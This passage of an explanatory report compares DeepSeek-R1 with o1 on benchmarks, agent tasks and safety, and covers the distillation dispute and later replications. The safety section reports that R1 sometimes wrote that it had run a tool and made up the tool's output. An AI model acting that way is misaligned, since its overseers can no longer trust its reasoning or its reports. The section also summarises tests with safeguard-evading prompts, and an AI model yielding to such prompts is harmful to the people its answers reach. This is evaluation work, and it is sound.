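The combined index is the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score. Students needed 251.5 to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and both models would have qualified. R1 led on the AMC 12 by less than half a question, and o1 led on the AIME by less than one question. DeepSeek does not say how it obtained o1's scores on these exams.

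R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 75% on AIME 2025. The exams have so few problems that a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. If R1 had mostly remembered the 2024 answers, it should have done far worse on the 2025 exam, which did not exist when DeepSeek finished training the model. Memorisation may have added a few points to R1's 2024 score, but it cannot explain most of it.

DeepSeek also had R1 attempt 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, including national olympiads. R1 solved 61.8% and GPT-4o 24.7%. R1 was better at number theory and algebra than at geometry and combinatorics. DeepSeek reports no result for o1, although a set of this size could have revealed a gap between R1 and o1 as small as about seven points, compared with about 20 for AIME.

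### Outside tests with close results

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran R1 on GPQA Diamond and measured 71.7%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. DeepSeek had reported 71.5%. Epoch made the same comparison for seven other developers' models and found no sign that any of them had inflated their scores. It also publishes its prompts and the models' answers and marks for each question, including R1's.

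Epoch AI lists results for both models in *o1* and *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. The second is mainly about a later version of R1 but includes the January model. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests and others from independent leaderboards.

| Test | o1 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level only | 95% | 93% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 62% | 57% |
| GPQA Diamond | 77% | 69% |
| SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations) | 40% | 31% |
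| OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025 (practice exams in the style of AIME) | 73% | 53% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 141 | 139 |

The 69% for R1 on GPQA Diamond is lower than the 71.7% in Epoch's check of developers' claims, but the difference is less than one standard error. With either figure, o1 was between five and eight points ahead, close to the gap DeepSeek had found. On Aider-Polyglot, o1's lead is eight points in DeepSeek's table and five in Epoch's.

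R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics except on the practice exams, where the 20-point gap is far larger than any in DeepSeek's own mathematical results. Harder problems may have exposed a difference that AIME did not, or Epoch's set-up may have suited R1 less well. Contamination could also explain R1's much higher score on AIME 2024, but its 75% on AIME 2025 counts against that. The set of practice exams is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, this result is a reason to doubt that equal averages on AIME meant equal ability in mathematics.

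R1 scored two points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. According to Epoch AI, o1 stayed at the top of the index for a little over three months, longer than any other model except GPT-4. DeepSeek's revised R1, released on 28 May 2025, matched o1's score of 141. Epoch AI cautions that developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The real gap between the original R1 and o1 could therefore be wider than two points.

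A second index gave almost the same result. In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) combined seven tests it had run itself and scored the revised R1 at 68, o1 at 62 and o3 at 70. It said R1 had improved by as much as the difference between o1 and o3, which is 8 points and would put the January version at about 60.

The two models were also close on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by subject experts. Epoch AI lists o1 at 8%. Opper, a company that offers access to many models, lists R1 at 9% in its profile *DeepSeek R1 (Jan '25)*. Both models failed more than 90% of the questions, so the result is better evidence of the exam's difficulty than of which model was better. Opper also gives R1 68% on AIME 2025, where DeepSeek reported 75%. The difference is one problem on one of the year's two papers, or two problems across both.

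Chatbot Arena rates models by which answers people prefer, whether or not those answers are correct. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google. The ranking was adjusted for style, because people tend to vote for longer and more neatly formatted answers. DeepSeek published the ranking in its paper and called the result a milestone for an openly licensed model. R1 had been released just four days earlier, so the site had had little time to collect votes. The ranking also depends on what visitors ask, and most people cannot check a long proof or program before voting. The tie is good evidence that people liked R1's answers about as much as o1's, which was far from obvious for a model whose training had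 concentrated on problems with checkable answers.

### Puzzles: the effect of effort

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared the models on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for these scores off the public web, so models are less likely to have trained on them. It ran o1 at all three of its effort settings.

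| Model | Puzzles solved | Average tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

ARC Prize called R1 competitive with o1 at low effort. At medium effort, o1 solved about twice as many puzzles as R1. Even o1-preview had done slightly better than R1, scoring 18% in the test described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

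In that earlier article, ARC Prize argued that a single score means little for models that can vary how long they think, and that testers should compare what models achieve with the same amount of computation. R1 looks better on that basis, because it used about as many tokens as o1 at low effort and scored five points lower. R1 wrote about 38,000 tokens per solved puzzle, while o1 wrote about 34,000 at low effort and 63,000 at high effort.

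The larger difference is that o1 did better when it thought for longer. Its score rose from 20.5% to 35% when a higher effort setting led it to write three times as many tokens. R1 had no such setting, so ARC Prize could not test whether it would have improved in the same way. R1-Zero used nearly as many tokens as o1 did at medium effort but solved fewer than half as many puzzles, so length alone evidently did not account for o1's lead. This is a hint that R1 might not have improved as o1 did.

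R1 was far cheaper. ARC Prize paid about 38 cents for each puzzle R1 solved and between $2.10 and $3.74 for each one o1 solved. These figures depend on the prices companies charged, so they reflect profit margins as well as computing costs. For a customer with a fixed budget and a way to check the answers, R1 could be the better choice even though it was the weaker model.

### Work that takes many steps

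The tests described so far consist of questions that a model answers in one go. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, instead gave each model a computer and a task. The model works in steps, running a command and using its output to choose the next one. The tasks come from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and METR paid human experts to do most of them to measure how long they take a person.

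METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025), R1 had a horizon of about 35 minutes on 76 tasks, slightly better than o1-preview and only two minutes longer than DeepSeek-V3.

In June 2025 METR published new estimates, after running R1 eight times on each of 131 tasks and adding a set of short tasks. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals, in minutes.

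| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 minutes (18 to 82) | 6.0 minutes |
| R1 | 27 minutes (14 to 51) | 4.3 minutes |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes (11 to 40) | 4.6 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 minutes (9 to 35) | 3.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes (4 to 18) | 1.7 minutes |

On these estimates, R1 stood between o1-preview and o1, but it fell slightly below o1-preview when METR required 80% success. The intervals for R1 and o1 overlap a great deal. This doesn't mean the two models were equal, because part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both alike. But METR's data don't establish a gap between them with any confidence.

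R1 may also have been at a disadvantage in METR's June evaluation. An agent's results depend on the program that gives the model information and carries out its commands, and METR usually improves that program for each model by trial and error. It spent about one working day on this for each of the DeepSeek models, less than it had spent on some earlier models. In March, under a week of such work had noticeably improved R1's results.

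The gap was much clearer on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. METR used six of its tasks, which are open-ended machine learning problems where better solutions earn higher scores. For R1, METR ran separate half-hour attempts and counted the best one, so a 16-hour budget meant the best of 32 attempts. With that budget, R1 did about as well as o1 did with one hour, and its result matched the 28th percentile of human experts. R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and well below o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model not trained as a reasoning model.

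METR was surprised that the long chain of thought had helped so little. It ruled out slow generation as the cause, because R1 divided its time between thinking and running commands much as the other models did. METR's staff read through the attempts and found that R1 sometimes issued no command, or several at once, when the instructions called for exactly one. R1 could write a medium-length program correctly on the first attempt, but when the program had a bug, it often failed to fix the bug after repeated tries and did not start over.

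R1 had this weakness even though it was known for stopping to reconsider its own work. In mathematics, it had learned to catch errors in its own text, which already contained all the information it needed. But debugging requires it to act, read the computer's output and change its plan, and DeepSeek had given it little practice at this. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and METR suspected that some basic training as an agent would have helped considerably.

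METR judged R1 comparable overall to o1-preview as an autonomous agent. It estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best models of any kind had seven months earlier, at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the price.

### Safety

DeepSeek's most detailed comparison with o1 concerns safety, and for this one it did collect o1's answers. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to violent crime, and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, a refusal, or a safe answer that engaged with the question and pointed out the risks. DeepSeek checked a sample against human judgements and found more than 95% agreement. It then repeated the test, combining questions from the set with prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

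| | Unsafe, asked directly | Refused, asked directly | Unsafe, with evasion | Refused, with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-1217 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |

When asked directly, the R1 service, with its filter, gave unsafe answers about as often as o1 but refused far less, so a user was more likely to get a safe and useful reply. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, it gave fewer unsafe answers than o1. Both systems avoided unsafe answers to these prompts mainly by refusing, and only about 8% of the answers from either were both safe and responsive.

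R1's rate of unsafe answers without the filter, 85.9%, is not directly comparable with o1's 12.1%, because o1's figure includes the effect of any filters that OpenAI runs around the model, which DeepSeek could not switch off. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is more informative, because V3 and R1 share a base model and DeepSeek tested both without a filter. V3's rate of unsafe answers roughly doubled under evasion, while R1's more than tripled. Something in R1's training had made it easier to mislead, but DeepSeek did not investigate what.

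The unfiltered figure hardly matters to the public for o1, which customers can reach only through services that OpenAI controls or authorises, but it matters a great deal for R1, because the filter does not come with the weights. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the third row of the table unless they build a filter themselves, and a person who wants unsafe answers has no reason to build one. DeepSeek cannot correct copies already downloaded. It warns that further training can weaken any safeguards the model has, and that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable.

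How much harm this could do depended on R1's capabilities. METR found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks, copy and maintain itself independently, or do general autonomous work beyond tasks that take an expert about half an hour. But METR had tested for autonomous action, so its results did not show how much R1 could help a person do harm by giving them instructions.

R1 without the filter did better on public safety tests than under evasion. It averaged 85.9% over six of them (by coincidence the same number as its unsafe rate under evasion), compared with 93.6% for o1. The filter raised R1's average to 95.0%. Most of the difference came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where unfiltered R1 scored only 35%. DeepSeek attributes this largely to copyright-related requests, such as for the lyrics of well-known songs, which R1 supplied. The averages therefore combine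 quite different kinds of failure and can hide how serious they are.

R1's visible reasoning also lowered its safety score. When DeepSeek judged only the final answers on HarmBench, unfiltered R1's score rose from 35% to 58%. So in many cases R1 wrote something unsafe while thinking but not in its reply. OpenAI had foreseen this when it decided to hide o1's chain of thought.

Visible reasoning is useful for oversight only if it accurately reflects what the model does, and in METR's tests R1's reasoning sometimes did not. R1 would write in its chain of thought that it had used a tool, make up the tool's output and continue, although no command had run. At other times it gave a solution with no chain of thought. Anyone with access to R1 could find such lapses by comparing its text with the computer's record of commands, but outsiders could not check o1 this way because its reasoning was hidden.

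## Nature's peer review and the dispute over copying from OpenAI

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, news reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If R1 had learned to reason by imitating o1, its scores would mostly be evidence that distillation works, which Huang and colleagues had shown two months earlier, and little evidence about RL. Scientific American summarised the accusation that September, when *Nature* published the R1 paper, but cited no logs, account records or copied passages that an outsider could check.

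### What "copying" could mean

The accusation can refer to at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The mildest version of the copying claim, which is hardly disputed, is that DeepSeek pretrained its base model on web text that included some output from OpenAI's models. People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, and any company that collects web pages on a large scale will collect some of them.

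A more serious charge is that DeepSeek deliberately gathered outputs from OpenAI's models and trained on them, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Some of the public evidence comes from a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which got several Chinese models to depart from their usual self-descriptions, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. DeepSeek-V3 then described itself as "created by OpenAI", and Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a sign of distillation. But a model could also pick up such a phrase from web pages where people had pasted ChatGPT's replies, so the result does not show that DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. The quoted answer also came from V3, not R1.

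The claim that R1 learned its reasoning from o1's chain of thought would, if true, be the most damaging to DeepSeek's paper. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what customers could see, since OpenAI showed them only a summary of the reasoning and published just eight full examples. This doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can imitate o1 without its hidden text. Huang and colleagues had done so with solutions they prompted OpenAI's models to write out, and DeepSeek could in principle have done the same.

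### DeepSeek's replies

In the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. It says it pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek doesn't estimate how many such pages there were. The pages could hardly have included answers from o1, because the pretraining data ran only to July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

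DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining. Developers often give a model their best data in this phase, so it would have been a natural place to add worked solutions from a stronger model. DeepSeek says all the data it used there came from crawling the web.

Even accidental copying may have helped. DeepSeek writes that the base model had seen a large amount of worked reasoning in its pretraining data, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, stressed the same dependence in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek needed a base model that already guessed fairly well. Solutions written by GPT-4 and posted online may have made it a better guesser. (Science News adds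 that DeepSeek had also trained the base model in the traditional supervised way, but by DeepSeek's account it did that only to V3, the chat model made from the same base.)

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. That denial doesn't cover the roughly 200,000 samples on other tasks that DeepSeek also used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek's account of R1's cold-start examples changed between versions of the paper. The preprint mentioned answers from unnamed models, while the longer version traces the examples to R1-Zero and V3. Sceptics may question the change, but it isn't evidence that the unnamed models were OpenAI's.

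R1-Zero is the best argument in DeepSeek's favour. During RL, it learned only from answers it had written itself, and it scored within two points of R1 on AIME. Any copying from o1 would have had to happen earlier, in the base model. But the base model solved only 15.6% of AIME problems before RL, and fine-tuning it on just a few thousand worked examples raised that to 59.0%. If DeepSeek had already trained it on many of o1's solutions, its starting score would probably have been much higher.

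### A control run on an older model

This argument relies on DeepSeek's own statement about the date of its pretraining data. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, so outsiders can't be sure that the data included nothing from o1. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B avoids this problem. Alibaba published that model in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so its pretraining could not have included o1's answers.

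After DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base version, as it had for R1-Zero, the model solved an average of 22.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

With so few problems, the 14.4-point gap over Alibaba's version is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the scores are treated as independent. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both models were tested on the same problems. The result is decent evidence that RL can improve a model's mathematics a good deal without any text from o1.

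The Qwen experiment is much weaker evidence about R1 itself. The trained Qwen model scored half as much as o1-preview and little more than a quarter as much as R1, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method reaches o1's level without help. Alibaba may also have collected web pages with answers from GPT-4, so the experiment rules out o1 as a source but not OpenAI's earlier models. Most importantly, it tests only whether copying was necessary, so the result would have been the same even if DeepSeek had secretly trained R1 on o1's answers.

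Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who also reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the training suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough to work without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a fair standard, though academic papers rarely have to prove that their authors did not use something.

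### What the review changed

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by describing the model in less human terms and adding technical details, including the kinds of data used in training and more about safety. At least part of the safety comparison with o1 was added after the preprint, since DeepSeek took many of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the preprint came out.

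Some of the more human descriptions remained. In the paper's January 2026 version, DeepSeek still writes of the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning, but it also warns that R1's lively reasoning style is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

Both referees who spoke publicly praised DeepSeek for submitting to peer review. Tunstall called it "a very welcome precedent", because it is hard to judge the risks these systems pose without such openness. Kambhampati said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which allowed others to check and improve its methods. Sun wanted other companies to do the same, and thought that almost all of 2025's work on RL for language models might have been influenced by R1.

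Kambhampati argued that rewarding only the final answer gives no reason to believe that the chain of thought describes how the model reached it. He also argued that a score on a fixed set of problems can't distinguish reasoning from memory. R1's results on exams held after its release considerably weaken the second objection, at least for remembered answers, but they don't affect the first.

Peer review could reveal little about whether DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI. The referees received the data DeepSeek had used for SFT and RL, so they could look for suspicious examples. But they couldn't reliably tell which model had written a solution, particularly if another model had rewritten it, and referees don't inspect a company's servers.

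A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* discusses this gap, and its author, an AI governance researcher, explains the argument in the blog post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. DeepSeek's 83-page supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming problems but not the data's source, collection method, biases or copyright status. The author compares this to reporting a chemistry experiment without naming the reagents. The commentary also questions DeepSeek's claims of novelty and low cost, and the review process.

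The commentary's strongest complaint is about data, and it is the only one that bears on the dispute with OpenAI. A record of where each set of examples came from would have given outsiders something to check DeepSeek's denial against, and the author proposes a standard template for such records. The criticism of the safety tests is also sound, though less damaging. DeepSeek tried prompts designed to get around R1's safeguards, but it prepared them in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the prompt until something works. The author also objects that DeepSeek never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces something harmful. That is a reasonable question for lawmakers and for companies that offer the model, but the answer would not change whether the paper's results are right.

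### The accusations of 2026

In 2026 the dispute became a matter of government policy, and most of the new accusations concerned other models. On 23 February Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, DeepSeek used Claude mainly for reasoning and evaluation tasks, in which Claude in effect served as a reward model for RL. The journal also cites a disclosure to a US House of Representatives committee in which OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees had written code to access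 American models.

In April the White House science office followed with a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the official statement that bears most directly on R1. They accuse DeepSeek of running an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data. That figure covers V3 but not the further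 training that produced R1.

The details fit the original R1 poorly. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The list omits o1 but includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough for DeepSeek to have used them. The skills the agencies say DeepSeek copied include legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent, but not competition mathematics or programming, although the agencies mention reasoning in general terms.

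The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025. They may also have unpublished evidence. As it stands, the advisory supports the charge that DeepSeek used American models' outputs in some of its training, but not the claim that R1 learned to reason from o1.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the accused companies responded to requests for comment.

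On 30 September OpenAI published its own report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on an operation to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI had seen dated from the first week of July 2026. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that it offered no hard evidence for the link. The report shows that OpenAI's hidden reasoning was a target in 2026, but not that anyone had obtained o1's reasoning in 2024, and the company OpenAI named was not DeepSeek.

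Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* cited people with direct knowledge who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Reuters version of the story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), names an upgraded V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The sources are anonymous. Even if they are right, claims about models from 2026 are not evidence about R1, which DeepSeek had finished more than a year and a half before OpenAI released Astra.

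## Replications that trained on R1's written solutions

Many of the groups that tried to reproduce R1 in early 2025 skipped reinforcement learning. They had R1 write solutions and fine-tuned smaller models on them, as DeepSeek had done with its six distilled models. Unlike o1, R1 showed its whole chain of thought, and DeepSeek's terms allowed anyone to train on it. The fine-tuning also took little compute, and one group needed only 26 minutes on 16 chips. Outsiders didn't have DeepSeek's set of 800,000 samples, so they made their own.

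### The usual steps

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, compared these projects and found that most worked in much the same way. A team collects questions, mainly in mathematics and programming, and removes duplicates. It often drops easy questions too, for instance those a small model already solves. R1 then writes one or more solutions to each question. A program called Math-Verify compares mathematical answers with the known ones, test cases check the code, and a language model judges most of the rest. The team keeps the solutions that pass and fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to minimise

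L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(c | q) ]

Here q is a question, c is R1's full text (chain of thought and answer), and π_θ(c | q) is the probability the student assigns to that text given the question. A lower L means the student is more likely to write what R1 wrote. Unlike a model trained with GRPO, the student writes no answers during training, so it can't learn from its own mistakes.

The method used to check answers can affect how much data is kept. When the company Bespoke Labs built a set of about 17,000 examples, a rule-based check kept 25% of the mathematical answers, while GPT-4o-mini as judge kept 73%, presumably because it accepted correct answers written in unusual forms.

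The projects also borrowed heavily from one another, and many took problems from the same collection, NuminaMath. Light-R1, one of these projects, found that several of the open datasets contained some MATH-500 problems. MATH-500 scores are therefore weaker evidence of these models' ability than AIME 2025 scores.

### Open R1

With *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face began the most explicit attempt to rebuild what DeepSeek had withheld. It planned to first reproduce the distilled models with data from R1, then reproduce the pure RL behind R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through the whole multi-stage process.

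For its first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, Hugging Face ran R1 on 512 H100 chips and generated about 800,000 solutions to 400,000 problems. Each chip produced 15 solutions an hour at first, and 25 after a software change. Training the student model took little compute, but generating the whole set at those rates takes between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours, a range that includes the 41,000 DeepSeek reported for training R1 once it had R1-Zero.

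Math-Verify found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Hugging Face used Llama 3.3 to recheck part of the rejected material, which recovered another 28,000 problems. The final dataset had about 220,000 problems, but training on 94,000 of them gave better results than training on the other 131,000, which included many simpler school questions. Hugging Face also tried using a reward model to choose among several correct solutions to the same problem, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

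In March 2025 Hugging Face released about 100,000 of R1's solutions to 10,000 Codeforces programming problems. It trained two models, called OlympicCoder, on these solutions and tested them on problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad, the contest OpenAI had entered with o1-ioi. The 7-billion-parameter version beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 32-billion-parameter version beat R1 itself.

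On 26 May it announced that the first step was complete. The final dataset, Mixture-of-Thoughts, contains 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face trained *OpenR1-Distill-7B* on this dataset, starting from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had used. The table compares this model and a February attempt with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
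|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B, February 2025 | 36.7% | 90.6% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek's model, same test | 43.3% | 91.6% | not reported | not reported |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B, May 2025 | 52.7% | 89.0% | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek's model, same test | 51.3% | 93.5% | 52.4% | 37.4% |

Hugging Face said that the February model matched DeepSeek's. It solved two fewer problems on AIME 2024 and scored the same, 40%, on AIME 2025. The May result is more reliable because Hugging Face averaged scores over 64 answers to each AIME problem. The May model was trained on less than half as many examples as DeepSeek's. It matched DeepSeek's model on three tests but scored 4.5 points lower on MATH-500, a larger gap than chance would readily explain.

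Hugging Face also reran the tests on all six of DeepSeek's distilled models. On MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, every score was within 2.5 points of the one DeepSeek reported. On AIME 2024, four of the six models scored lower than DeepSeek reported, and the largest scored 63% instead of 70%. Hugging Face thought the differences probably came from the number of answers sampled per question, but seven points is a lot to attribute to sampling when each problem gets 64 answers.

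The project's page still lists Open R1 as a work in progress, and the latest news there is the announcement of 26 May 2025. Hugging Face released working code for GRPO but has not announced completing the second or third step.

### OpenThoughts and the choice of data

Most teams chose their data by intuition, but Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices mattered. In each experiment they changed one step in making the data, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. They held back four other tests, including AIME 2025, until the experiments were over.

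The source of the questions mattered a great deal. Programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for a mixture of 16 sources, so variety did not help by itself. Keeping the questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, raised scores by four to six points over a random choice. Asking R1 for 16 solutions to one question worked nearly as well as using 16 different questions, which made it far easier to build a large dataset from a few good sources.

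Checking the answers brought no clear benefit. In mathematics, models trained on examples that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0%, and those trained on a random selection averaged 41.6%. Nearly every project, including DeepSeek's own, nevertheless discarded wrong solutions. Filtering may not help because a long solution with a wrong result can still contain many sound steps, and a strict filter tends to remove the hardest questions. In RL, by contrast, the entire training signal comes from checking the answers.

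The best teacher Guha and colleagues found was QwQ-32B, the March 2025 successor to Alibaba's preview model. Using it instead of R1 raised the average score by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 points with mathematical data, although R1 itself scored higher on several of the tests, by eight points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They did not establish why QwQ-32B was the better teacher.

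They then applied the best choices to 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. The table gives their own measurements for the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, and its predecessors.

| Model, 7 billion parameters | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
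| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 38.0% | 33.2% |

OpenThinker3 scored almost 15 points higher than OpenThinker2 on AIME 2025 with only slightly more data, so the choices and the new teacher clearly helped. Its lead over DeepSeek's model on that exam is believable, since Hugging Face had measured a similar score for DeepSeek's model. I​ts 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond isn't believable, because it relies on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model, while DeepSeek reported 49.1% and Hugging Face measured 52.4%. The lower score probably comes from a test set-up that suited the model badly. With Hugging Face's figure, the two models are about equal in science.

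### A thousand examples or fewer

Two groups looked instead for the smallest dataset that would work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. They didn't require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's in a later version, s1.1.

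Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples raised its score from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. Muennighoff and colleagues then controlled how long the model reasoned, using a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, their program inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, so the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it counts again and finds three.

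Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, which is weak evidence that forcing a model to keep thinking makes it better. Adding "Wait" twice gained one problem, and adding "Hmm" twice gained none. After about six additions the score levelled off, and too many could make the model repeat itself in a loop. The method is more convincing as a way to shorten thinking, and accuracy fell predictably as the thinking was cut.

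They also tried sampling answers to each problem until one fitted under a length limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, apparently because the model tended to write long answers when it had started badly and had to backtrack. Lambert had suggested that OpenAI might have made its plot of o1's accuracy against test-time compute by sorting ordinary answers by length. With s1, a similar procedure produced a falling curve instead of a rising one like o1's.

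Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples. They started from tens of millions of mathematical problems and kept 817 that even R1 and other strong models often failed. The solutions came from people and from several models, R1 among them, and Ye and colleagues selected those that explained the difficult steps and checked their own results. After fine-tuning on this set, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500, up from 16.5% and 79.4%. (The s1 group had measured 26.7% on AIME for the same starting model, so ten points of LIMO's improvement may come from how its authors tested the baseline.)

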